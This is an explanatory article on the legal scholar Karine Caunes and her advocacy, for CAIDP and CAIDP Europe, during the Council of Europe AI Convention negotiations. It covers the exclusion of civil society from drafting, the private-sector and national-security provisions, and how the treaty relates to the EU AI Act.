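# Karine Caunes on the Council of Europe AI Convention and EU AI regulation

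## Who Karine Caunes is and which two laws she has worked on

Karine Caunes is a European law scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. She represented the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil-society organisation, in the talks of 2022 to 2024 that produced an international treaty on AI at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. She has also worked on the European Union's AI Act, as head of CAIDP's European branch and then of the Centre for AI and Digital Humanism (Digihumanism). Her record is of interest mainly because she argued for a treaty from inside the talks while representing an organisation that objected to how states were writing it and to what they left out.

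### Career

Caunes trained as an EU lawyer. In June 2009 she defended her doctoral thesis, in French, at the European University Institute in Florence, on conflicts between EU law and national law. Caunes (2009) found that courts take three positions. The European Court of Justice treats the primacy of EU law as absolute. Some national courts accept it only within limits set by higher national norms. Others see two separate legal systems and give EU rules priority only when applying them. Caunes argued that the EU and its member states together form a further, shared legal system whose validity has several sources. The thesis does not concern AI, but the AI Act is an EU law and depends on the principle of primacy.

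Two short profiles list her other academic posts without dates. According to CAIDP Europe's *Karine Caunes*, she was a Jean Monnet Research Fellow at New York University and a visiting scholar at Columbia Law School. RegHorizon's *Karine Caunes* adds that she has taught at eight institutions, including ones in Lisbon and Ljubljana, and has worked as senior lawyer and course director in European public law at the Academy of European Law, which trains practising lawyers.

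She became editor-in-chief of the European Law Journal, which belongs to the US publisher Wiley, after the journal's boards resigned on 31 January 2020. Times Higher Education's *Mass resignations at Wiley journal over academic independence* (2020) puts the number of academics who resigned at 20. In a statement that appears in Retraction Watch's *Entire board of law journal resigns in a small act of resistance* (2020), the departing editors wrote that Wiley had tried in 2018 to appoint chief editors without consulting the boards. Wiley then agreed to an open selection process but would not put it into the new contract. The company replied that the next team would have authority over editorial policy and could appoint a new board.

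By November, Caunes was announcing the journal's new direction. In *Editorial*, Caunes (2020) urged legal scholars to help rebuild European integration instead of only describing its crises. Lawyers, she wrote, "are meant to provide legal answers to real‐life problems". She called integration through law one of the best means available, though not an end in itself or a panacea. She mentioned the digital revolution only in a list of topics for the journal to cover. Still, the editorial partly explains why the editor of a law journal would attend a treaty negotiation.

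She went there for CAIDP, a non-profit in Washington, DC that assesses governments' AI policies, advises governments and international bodies, and trains people for policy work. According to CAIDP, she was on its board from 2021 to 2024. She was also its global program director, headed its academic network, and ran its main publication, the AI and Democratic Values Index, which then compared the public policies of 80 countries, 24 of them European. *Karine Caunes*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), also mentions expert work for UNESCO and the OECD.

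Caunes then served as executive director of CAIDP Europe, in charge of strategy and of research and policy work. According to CAIDP Europe's *Who we are*, a notary's deed of April 2024 legally established it as an international non-profit association under Belgian law, with its office in Brussels. CAIDP Europe described its contribution to CAIDP's mission as implementing the AI Act. Her job there was therefore largely about putting a finished law into practice, whereas she had worked on the treaty while states were still drafting it.

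Caunes most likely now runs Digihumanism, edits the European Law Journal and no longer has a post at CAIDP itself, but the sources differ. *Karine Caunes*, an undated profile for the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP), describes her as executive director of Digihumanism and still editor-in-chief of the journal. EIPA's profile, also undated, still gives CAIDP Europe as her employer. CAIDP's list of its people, recent enough to appear under a 2026 transparency award, includes her as a former board member but not among the staff, and shows April Yoder as editor of the Index. It is unclear whether Digihumanism succeeded CAIDP Europe or is a separate venture.

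### Two institutions, two kinds of law

The Council of Europe, often confused with the EU, is a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, including all 27 EU members. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 have ratified, and for the court in Strasbourg that applies it. Its main legal tool is the treaty, which places duties on a state once that state ratifies it. How far a judge can apply a treaty directly depends on the national constitution.

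An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies in every member state without ratification or a national law to implement it, and it can impose duties directly on companies.

The treaty took about five years to make. In 2019 the Council of Europe set up an Ad hoc Committee on AI, known as CAHAI, to study whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. CAIDP was an observer. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), CAIDP's page of documents on the treaty, includes its comments on CAHAI's draft, in which CAIDP stressed "the importance of creating a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one that cuts across sectors. CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework.

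The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, gave the drafting to a successor, the Committee on AI (CAI). Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists ten CAI meetings from April 2022 to March 2024, when the committee settled the text. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, also took part. The ministers adopted the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI Convention) on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September.

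The AI Convention binds the states that join it, and the EU can join too. In June 2025 the European Commission sent the member states a proposal that it should, along with the *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The Council of Europe's text (2024) requires each party to apply the rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It sets a looser duty for other companies and largely exempts national security. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the law scholar Stoyanova links the treaty's coverage of public and private actors to its origin in a negotiation between states.

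Even where the rules apply in full, they leave governments a lot of discretion. Many articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe (2024) explains this phrase in an explanatory report, which helps with reading the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. A state may pass new legislation or keep its existing laws, and non-binding guidance and administrative circulars can also count as measures. According to the report, no provision is meant to create new human rights, and the aim is to make existing ones effective where AI is in use. A critic could fairly say that this requires little. The defence is that 46 European states and eleven others with very different legal systems were never going to agree on one detailed rulebook, and that existing human rights law is already binding.

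The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly to companies. It bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. It binds suppliers of AI systems and many of those who use them at work, including public bodies. Alexandra Jouclard, a Paris lawyer interviewed by the French legal newspaper JSS for *AI Act* (2026), points out that some duties apply wherever the supplier is, as long as the system concerns users in the EU.

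Enforcement differs just as much. Under the AI Convention, each party must provide its own independent oversight, and the parties meet in a Conference of the Parties to follow up on progress. No Council of Europe body can fine a company for breaching the convention. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities police AI systems, and the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The Commission has had wide powers of investigation since 2 August 2026, according to Atlantico's *Watermarking, ChatGPT surveillé* (2026). Fines can reach 35 million euros, or more for companies with a large enough turnover. EU officials defend the law by arguing that companies must assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026).

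Suppose a woman loses a welfare benefit because a public office relied on a faulty AI system. The AI Convention obliges her state to make legal remedies available for violations of human rights. Article 14 also calls for her to have enough information to contest the decision and a real possibility of complaining to a competent authority. But she has to find all this in her own country's law, since the treaty has no complaints body. If she gets no remedy from the national courts and her state belongs to the Council of Europe, she can try the European Court of Human Rights, where her case would rest on the older European Convention on Human Rights.

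The AI Act, as adopted, explicitly gives her two rights. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account but does not have to give her a ruling. Article 86 lets her ask the office for a clear explanation of the part the system played in the decision, provided the system is one of the listed high-risk kinds. This second right depends on the Act's high-risk rules, which Atlantico described in September 2026 as still postponed. Neither article provides for damages, so she would have to seek compensation under national liability law or, if the office misused her personal data, data protection law.

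The AI Act is therefore much stronger against a company, at least on paper. The AI Convention has a wider reach, because it is open to states far outside the EU and concerns human rights in general, so an advocate has reasons to want both.

### What an observer could do

CAIDP took part in the CAI as an observer. Under the committee's rules, according to Digital Watch, observers could send representatives to meetings, but only member states could vote, with one vote each. The committee admitted organisations as observers, not individuals. The digital-rights group Homo Digitalis also took part in both committees, joining CAHAI in 2020 and the CAI in 2022.

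An observer could have influence without a vote. The explanatory report also describes the eleven outside states as observers, and one of them, the United States, could still get what it wanted because a treaty without it would be less valuable to everyone else. CAIDP had no such leverage. It could submit comments, make its case to delegates and go public. It was also one of many, as the Council of Europe counted 68 representatives of civil society and industry among the observers. From January 2023, states drafted the text in a group that excluded observers.

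CAIDP nevertheless calls Caunes its "lead-negotiator" in the talks. This may mean that she headed CAIDP's delegation and put its case to the governments, but she had no power to accept or refuse a clause, and the title is not evidence that any clause is her work. EIPA says more carefully that she "represented CAIDP in the negotiations".

The same care applies to opinions. The 2020 editorial carries her name, so its views are hers, as are any words a reporter quotes from her. Much of the rest is unsigned. CAIDP and three other organisations jointly issued the January 2023 protest about the drafting group, and no individual signed it, so its views should be attributed to the organisations, whatever part she had in writing it. Similarly, CAIDP Europe's *About us* page contains a pointed complaint about lobbying: of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with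 industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Caunes was in charge of policy there, so the page is good evidence of her organisation's position, though the wording may be someone else's.

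## The closing of the treaty talks to civil society, 2022 to 2023

Civil-society organisations took part in preparing the treaty for two years before states shut them out of the drafting. The preparatory committee, CAHAI, let them speak, submit written proposals and join working groups, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). Wade Hoxtell wrote the study for the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, and interviewed seven people, most of whom took part in the later talks.

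When CAHAI held its last session, four organisations praised this access and asked for the same once states began to negotiate. They also regretted "many Member States' clear intention to narrow the scope" of any future treaty in AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, which CAIDP did not sign. Some states, then, wanted a narrower treaty months before anyone proposed to draft it in private.

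### The EU asks for time

The first dispute in the treaty talks was about speed. In 2022 the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the European Commission had no mandate to negotiate a treaty on the same subject. In August the Commission wrote to EU governments telling them to hold back from the talks, according to a report by the news site Euractiv that appears in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

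The CAI held its second plenary from 21 to 23 September, after its chair had circulated a first text, the "zero draft". According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session, the EU delegation explained that neither the Commission nor any EU member state could take an official position on the draft until the mandate arrived, though they could ask questions. This kept more than half of the Council of Europe's members out of any real bargaining.

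CAIDP and seven other signatories protested against the EU's proposals for the talks in a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society responds to the Council of Europe Treaty on AI*. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* places the statement after the September meeting. The EU had suggested starting with minor provisions such as the preamble, which the signatories thought a waste of time because CAHAI had already worked through many of the hard questions with the support of EU states. The EU also wanted to revise how the committee consulted and communicated, and the signatories defended the existing rules on including observers.

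They worried most about the EU's proposal to "align" the treaty with the AI Act. They argued that the two texts had different purposes and that aligning them would diminish the Council of Europe. Alignment would also make the Council's non-EU members, almost half the total, wait for a law that would not apply to them.

A treaty that contradicted the AI Act would have left EU member states with conflicting obligations. In November 2022 the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate on matters within the EU's exclusive competence, "in order to protect the integrity of Union law", as quoted by Statewatch. But Hoxtell found that Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, and that serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

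In January 2023 the Council of Europe still planned to finish by September. The committee settled the text in March 2024, about six months late, without the long halt that the signatories had feared.

### The drafting group

The September plenary also produced the decision that excluded observers, though participants disagree about whether the committee actually made it. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) includes the creation of a drafting group of "potential Parties" to the treaty to prepare the text and report to the plenary. Only states and the EU could fit that description.

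The International Chamber of Commerce, a business observer, gave another account in its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said that the United States proposed the group, that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in favour, and that the committee never formally approved the idea, although the minutes presented it as approved. Euractiv, as Statewatch quotes it, reported the same and added that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the United States pressured the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

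The list of decisions is dated 23 September, the last day of the meeting, and the committee adopted it before closing, so officials are unlikely to have added the decision weeks later. Delegates may still have discussed the idea without taking a separate vote, then approved a long list that recorded it as a decision. In that case both accounts would be roughly right.

The committee clearly endorsed the group at its next plenary, from 11 to 13 January 2023, whatever had happened in September. CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of INGOs, which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, had written to the chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asking for a place in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to sit and listen. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session records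 that four member states supported closer observation. ICC names Slovenia and Austria among the sympathetic delegations. By its account, the United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the decision, and all the others agreed.

According to Hoxtell, the European Commission initially favoured open drafting but gave way when some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

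At the same meeting, the committee admitted four more organisations as observers, including the European consumer group BEUC. They could attend the plenary, but the drafting took place elsewhere.

On 17 January, CAIDP, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials issued a mildly worded statement. They said they were "concerned" but would keep commenting on the draft and looked forward to a treaty.

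By 28 January, seven organisations, again including CAIDP, had turned mainly to the treaty's content. In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), they asked the drafters to treat CAHAI's final report as a baseline, ban AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, and make impact assessments of public-sector AI mandatory and public. They also mentioned a new EU court judgment on the transparency of committee meetings but acknowledged that it did not bind the Council of Europe.

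Another letter went to the chair and secretariat on 4 July. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), the signatories "deeply regret" the exclusion and repeat most of the January demands. It is unclear whether CAIDP signed this letter.

### The article of 24 January

Caunes co-wrote a much angrier article for Verfassungsblog, *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), with Merve Hickok, CAIDP's chair and research director, and Marc Rotenberg, its founder and president. Hickok and Rotenberg had represented CAIDP at the September plenary, but Caunes is not on the list of participants for that meeting.

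CAIDP's index rates countries on two kinds of transparency. The first is whether people have a right to "examine the logic of automated systems". The Council of Europe's own modernised privacy convention includes such a right, and CAHAI had called transparency in AI systems "of paramount importance". The second is whether a government lets the public take part in making AI policy and publishes the relevant documents. CAIDP had marked the United States down on this second measure because a national security commission on AI, led by technology executives and the defence industry, had met in private. Caunes and her colleagues now applied the same measure to the Council of Europe, which had called for the democratic governance of AI in a 2020 resolution.

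The comparison with a black box is weaker than the title suggests. People need the reasons for an algorithm's decision because it already affects them, while a draft clause does not yet affect anyone. Negotiators may also find it easier to change their minds if they have not announced a position. But the complaint about policy-making does not depend on the comparison, because a body that writes law on human rights should hear the public whatever the law's subject.

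Caunes and her colleagues also argued that the closure was "at odds with" the committee's terms of reference, but they did not cite a clause. Hoxtell agrees and describes the terms as requiring meaningful participation by civil society. Schneider had already answered at the January plenary that Council of Europe practice is to involve outside groups in negotiating treaties, but not to open every step to everybody. If the terms require meaningful participation and nothing more specific, whether the closure was consistent with them depends on how much observers could do from the plenary.

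The authors first explained the decision as a poor choice of precedent. They believed the Council of Europe had followed the example of the Cybercrime Convention of 2001, which was about cooperation between police forces. Civil society had been "welcome at the table" for the Council's modernised privacy convention, which protects individuals. The contrast is apt because the AI treaty was also meant to protect rights. However, the authors wrongly placed the drafting of the Cybercrime Convention shortly after the attacks of September 2001. Experts had negotiated most of it before then.

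They also blamed the "urging of non-Member States". The evidence for an American role is fairly strong, because ICC had an observer at the talks and Hoxtell's interviews support its account. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* repeats Euractiv's account, so it is not separate confirmation. The official reports do not name the country that made the proposal. But the phrase understates the role of European governments. The United Kingdom, a member state with a vote, had supported the idea from the start, and the EU helped to save it in January.

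They also blamed the Commission, which they believed hoped to spread the AI Act around the world through the Council of Europe and give it the kind of influence that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already had. The passages of the negotiating mandate that Statewatch quotes are more defensive and focus on keeping EU law intact. Hoxtell found that the EU wanted both to avoid a conflict with the AI Act and to get its regulatory philosophy into the treaty. So the claim about the Commission's ambition was largely right, but that ambition explains the delay far better than it explains the closed drafting, which the Commission had not wanted at first.

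According to the article, the Commission's involvement had also changed who came to Strasbourg. Many delegates now had "the economic portfolio" and had worked on the AI Act, rather than being the human rights experts one would expect. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2023) for the January plenary supports this only in part. Ireland's two delegates are from its enterprise department, and two of Bulgaria's three are from the ministry of innovation and growth. But all three German delegates are from the justice ministry, as are the Danish and Portuguese delegates. France sent a lawyer from the foreign ministry's human rights section, a judge from the justice ministry and an official from the economy ministry.

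The claim fits the Commission itself better. Of the seven people it sent in September, five worked for its digital policy department, one worked for its justice department, and one was a trainee. However, the complaint was about a change, and confirming one would require a comparison with attendance at CAHAI.

### The case for drafting in private

At the January plenary, Schneider defended the drafting group as one stage of a process that had begun in the open. CAHAI had involved civil society, academics and industry extensively, and its work had gone into the zero draft. A revised version also took account of observers' comments. From then on, a plenary would take place before and after each meeting of the drafting group. Observers could propose wording at the first plenary. They would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within a few days of the drafting session and could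 comment again up to and during the next plenary.

Government officials gave Hoxtell more practical reasons. A smaller group would work faster, states would speak more frankly, and leaks of countries' positions had been complicating the talks. This is a serious argument, because a delegate who suggests a concession in front of dozens of observers may read about it the next day and have to withdraw it.

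The committee also released the zero draft after the January plenary and a consolidated working draft on 7 July 2023, three days after the observers' letter. In December it decided to publish the text from the second reading, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The public could therefore read the text at intervals but could not follow the negotiations behind it.

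Observers had less opportunity to participate than Schneider had promised. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so organisations could not share them with their members for comment. The timetable also left little time for comments. According to Hoxtell, civil-society groups often had to repeat their written points aloud in the plenary to be sure anyone had noticed them. This fell short of the meaningful participation they were supposed to have, and it strengthens the complaint about the terms of reference.

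### Did exclusion change the treaty?

Closing the talks to civil society probably did not change the treaty's main bargains. The two largest disputes were whether the treaty should bind private companies and whether it should cover national security. On both, governments arrived with limits set at home that observers were unlikely to persuade them to change. Some delegations had already suggested concentrating on the public sector at a September 2022 plenary that observers attended.

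Civil society also had some influence from outside the drafting group. Hoxtell credits it with the duty in Article 16 to assess the impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on environmental impact in the explanatory report. A government participant confirmed to him that the groups' arguments had affected negotiating positions. But Article 16 is a doubtful example, because the zero draft already had a chapter on risk and impact assessment, and in January Schneider himself proposed adding a general duty to assess to the treaty. Observers may have helped to keep the duty in the treaty, but it was under discussion before the drafting group began work.

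The list of possible bans is the provision most likely to have been lost in the closed drafting sessions. The zero draft defined practices that states might prohibit, including certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring. The adopted treaty, according to the summary on CAIDP's documents page, only requires parties to "assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures" where the risks may be incompatible with human rights. If observers had been admitted to the drafting group, they would surely have argued for the stronger version, since CAIDP and its allies had asked for prohibitions on 28 January. It is less clear that they would have succeeded, because they could already make the same case in the plenary, and most governments preferred a flexible treaty that many countries would sign.

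The rule also kept companies out of the drafting group, but they seem to have minded much less. Hoxtell found that their representatives realised early on that the treaty would not directly impose new duties on companies, and that their attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Governments were already heading towards a text that business could accept, so exclusion did more harm to the groups that wanted to change it.

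The damage to the treaty's legitimacy is easier to establish, because it does not require guessing what observers would have achieved. States wrote a treaty on democracy and human rights in meetings that civil society could not observe, after CAHAI had shown that a more open process could work. Hoxtell argues that this exclusion and the limited representation of the Global South made the treaty less democratic. He sees a chance to do better in the Conference of the Parties, where the states that ratify first will largely shape the rules of procedure.

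## Private companies and national security in the treaty, 2023 to 2026

The first drafts of the treaty put companies and public bodies under the same rules. The final text has a looser duty for most companies and an exemption for national security.

### How the scope narrowed

The zero draft of 2022 covered AI activities "undertaken by public or private actors" and gave people affected by AI systems specific rights, such as rights to human review and to access the relevant records. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the wording on private actors and most of these rights had disappeared by July 2023. It is hard to establish which governments wanted these changes. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the committee's secretariat replied that they were not public.

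The committee left rival proposals in the draft of 18 December 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) has three options for companies. Option A made no distinction between public and private bodies. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, but required states to take only "appropriate steps" for other private entities. Option C started from the same general rule as A, but a later chapter would have let states deal with the risks from companies "progressively".

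The draft had four versions of a clause on national security. Two released a state from applying the treaty when it was protecting "essential" security interests, if the state respected international law. A third let a state take the measures "that it determines are necessary", which would have left that judgment to each government. The fourth and narrowest let a state restrict only particular provisions, and only where the AI activity was necessary to protect essential security interests. The draft's only proposal on national defence was to exclude it from the treaty completely.

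### Washington and Brussels

The United States said from the start that it could accept binding rules only for the public use of AI, including use by government contractors. Hoxtell attributes this to the fact that Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI and the president had little power to regulate companies by executive order. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the American position. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let states opt out, while the United States wanted it to cover companies only in states that opted in.

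A government could have spared its companies under either model, but with an opt-out it would have had to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty. Hoxtell found that the final text let the United States avoid that embarrassment.

The two sides' roles were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it because any country might one day join, and they did not want states that disregard human rights, such as China, to join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had not given the Commission a mandate to agree, since they had also insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The Americans eventually gave way. Hoxtell's sources for this include a civil-society representative as well as a government participant, so it is probably not just an account that flatters the Americans.

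Civil society's two main demands were that the treaty cover private companies and that it cover national security. The United States and its allies were therefore the main obstacle to the first, and the EU was the main obstacle to the second.

### What Article 3 requires

The final clause on companies is closest to Option B. Article 3 applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. A party can do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the treaty's principles and its rules on remedies, risk assessment and implementation, or by taking "other appropriate measures".

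When it signs or ratifies the treaty, a party has to declare which route it has chosen, and it can change its declaration at any time. Its existing human rights obligations continue to apply whichever route it takes.

A party also need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding" that it conducts them in line with international law and respects its democratic institutions. This wording is looser than most of the December versions. It drops the word "essential" and changes respect for international law from a condition, introduced by "if", to an understanding. Under the older wording, a government that broke international law would arguably have lost the exemption.

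The treaty excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A police force, an intelligence service and a supermarket might all buy the same face-recognition product. One country might have chosen to apply the treaty fully to companies, and another to take "other appropriate measures".

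The police use the product to find a burglar. They are a public authority, so both countries must apply all the rules, including those on discrimination, risk assessment and remedies.

The intelligence service uses it to follow a suspected foreign agent. Neither country has to apply the treaty to this use, whatever it has declared about companies. In Europe the service must still comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, but the suspect cannot rely on the AI Convention's rules on records and complaints, which might have helped to prove misuse. Babická and Giacomin point out in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the exemption depends on the activity, not the type of body. It could therefore also cover police officers on a counter-espionage case, or a company that runs cameras for the intelligence service.

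The supermarket uses the product to spot people it suspects of shoplifting. The first country must have measures that make shops deal with the risk of false matches and give anyone turned away by mistake an effective remedy. The second country must also address these risks, but it could do so through guidance to retailers, a voluntary code or an existing privacy law. A strong privacy law might protect shoppers there just as well. If the police hired the supermarket to look for wanted people, the full rules would apply to that work in both countries.

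### The appeals of 2023 and 2024

Civil-society groups addressed national security in September 2023, before a session of the closed drafting group. According to CAIDP, they warned that the proposed exemptions could help authoritarian governments and offered the negotiators two alternatives. The treaty could either not mention national security, so that the ordinary rules would apply to it, or treat it as a legitimate reason to restrict rights, provided that the restriction had a clear basis in law and was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

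The second alternative was more realistic. Several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights already work this way, so the groups were asking European governments to accept a familiar test. It would also have required governments to justify restrictions under the treaty, which an exemption would not. The narrowest December proposal came fairly close to this, though it did not mention proportionality, so at least some people in the talks were evidently prepared to consider the idea.

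On 23 January 2024 CAIDP sought support for a citizens' declaration on the negotiations. By March, about 100 organisations had signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). They wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally and to contain no "blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. They argued mainly that private companies supply most AI systems and often use them, so a treaty that excluded them would miss much of the danger. The signatories included EUROMIL, a European organisation of military associations and trade unions, which is an unusual opponent of a defence exemption.

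CAIDP signed the letter, as did Rotenberg and Hickok as individuals. Caunes is not listed as a signatory. Hoxtell attributes a similar argument about private-sector risks to her and dates it to 2024, but the study's references contain only a 2023 LinkedIn article under "Caunes, Parrón", so those words may not be hers.

*Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (Hickok and Shattuck, 2024), co-written by CAIDP's president, also proposed a compromise that would keep the treaty broad but give reluctant countries more time to implement it. If necessary, the United States could accept the whole treaty and take an exception when it ratified. Hickok and Shattuck noted that the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had all endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which do not distinguish between public and private AI.

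The comparison with the OECD is weaker than it looks, because the OECD's principles are not binding. The compromise also came close to the opt-out the Commission had proposed, and would have required the United States to exempt its companies openly. Still, it would have kept the standard high for the other countries, and Hickok and Shattuck were right that one government's domestic difficulties did not have to determine the rule for every country.

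### PACE's amendments and Caunes's response

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, gives an opinion on each draft treaty before the ministers adopt it. In April 2024 PACE unanimously welcomed the AI treaty but called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole". It proposed amendments on three other matters. PACE wanted a state to be able to limit the treaty for national security or defence only if the state's activities complied with international human rights law. It also wanted states to restrict or even ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, and the treaty to include a specific provision on health and the environment.

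Caunes, by then executive director of CAIDP Europe, responded in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* with her clearest statement on the treaty's content. She congratulated PACE for listening to experts and civil society, and called on the ministers "to adopt the recommendations of the Parliamentary Assembly prior to final adoption".

The ministers adopted none of the three amendments as PACE had proposed them. On national security, they kept the "understanding" about international law, which is weaker than a condition. They did not change the duty to assess the need for a ban. The treaty has no article on health and the environment.

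PACE was largely asking ministers to restore wording that negotiators had considered and dropped only months earlier. The December draft included an article on health, with the environment in square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on it. A bracketed paragraph would have required states to set up mechanisms for bans, and three of the four security clauses made respect for international law a condition. The ministers adopted the treaty about a month after PACE's request, and any change would probably have meant reopening negotiations with the outside states.

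The amendments that Caunes supported would not have closed the loophole for companies either. Even if the ministers had accepted them all, each government could still have chosen not to apply the treaty fully to private actors. PACE instead asked the Council of Europe's member states to apply it fully to them when they ratified it.

CAIDP Europe later concluded in *Strategic Priority 2* that states had obtained "a very concerning carve-out" for military, defence and national security uses of AI. This judgment covers both the treaty and the AI Act and does not mention companies. The document is unsigned, so the judgment is attributed here to the organisation, which Caunes led. CAIDP Europe planned to press for safeguards based on the case law of the two European courts and for national registers of AI systems. It also wanted to stop the carve-out from becoming a "slippery slope" towards exempting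 all law enforcement. This worry is reasonable because the same police force can handle both national security cases and ordinary crime.

### How serious are the gaps?

Defenders of the national security clause usually argue that security services must still obey international law. This is correct, and it matters most in Europe, where people can take a case to the European Court of Human Rights. Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, accept that human rights law still applies even to national defence. But they object that the court normally asks whether a restriction was necessary and proportionate, while the treaty exempts the whole field in advance. They also acknowledge that the court has been inconsistent about how much freedom it allows governments in security cases.

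The exemption removes AI-specific duties that might prevent a violation or help expose one, although it does not legalize unlawful surveillance. This is a serious loss because people seldom know when someone is watching them.

Babická and Giacomin are less convincing on the research exemption. They object that it rules out an early check on new technology, but they do not discuss the exception for risky testing. Under that exception, the treaty could cover a face-recognition system that was tested on real shoppers before it went on sale.

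The private-sector clause is harder to judge. Every party has a binding duty to address the risks from private-sector AI, so Hoxtell goes too far in sometimes describing it as simply excluded from the treaty. But it is hard to work out what this duty requires. Here too, a state can use administrative or voluntary measures instead of new legislation. Babická and Giacomin complain that neither the treaty nor the report explains what counts as "other appropriate measures", and Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two routes.

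Part of the reason is that the stricter route is also flexible. Article 1 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires a state's measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm, so a country that applied every chapter to companies could still regulate many of them lightly. Stoyanova also compares the basic duty to states' positive obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, which can require states to protect people from harm by private parties.

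The looser route probably changes least in European countries with strong privacy and equality laws. It matters more in a country with few such laws and no equivalent of the European Court of Human Rights. A government there could issue voluntary guidance and claim to have complied, and that claim would be hard to disprove.

Supporters of the compromise argue that a stricter treaty would have attracted fewer countries. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. This was easy for them because the AI Act would apply to companies in the EU anyway. The benefit has so far been modest. The United States signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have also signed,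 and the case for the compromise would be stronger if they ratified.

PACE expected the Conference of the Parties to interpret the treaty dynamically and to "foster advances over time, through reporting requirements and peer pressure". This could work because governments can extend their declarations to cover companies fully without renegotiating the treaty. However, they can also reduce that coverage, and the conference cannot begin its work until the treaty is in force.

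### Signature, ratification and the position in December 2026

Some of the treaty's critics still want countries to join, mainly because each government can close the private-sector gap on its own. Babická and Giacomin call the treaty "a crucial step" and urge other states to follow Norway, which declared when it signed that it would apply the full rules to companies. They also want governments to apply the treaty as far as possible to research and defence. Joining early would also give a country a say in the conference's rules, including how much the parties must report. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's principles could help judges and others interpret human rights law as it applies to AI.

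In her April 2024 statement, Caunes wanted the ministers to improve the text before they adopted it. She did not directly address signature or ratification, but she endorsed PACE's recommendations as a whole, including its request that member states cover companies fully when they ratified. She thus indirectly supported ratification on PACE's terms, but the statement does not show whether she wanted states to join once the ministers had left the text unchanged. CAIDP's page of treaty documents does not show this either, because it ends with the treaty's adoption and the plans for the signing ceremony.

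Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database still listed 21 signatories on 23 October (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). They are the EU, fifteen Council of Europe states outside the EU, and five countries outside the Council of Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed.

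Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

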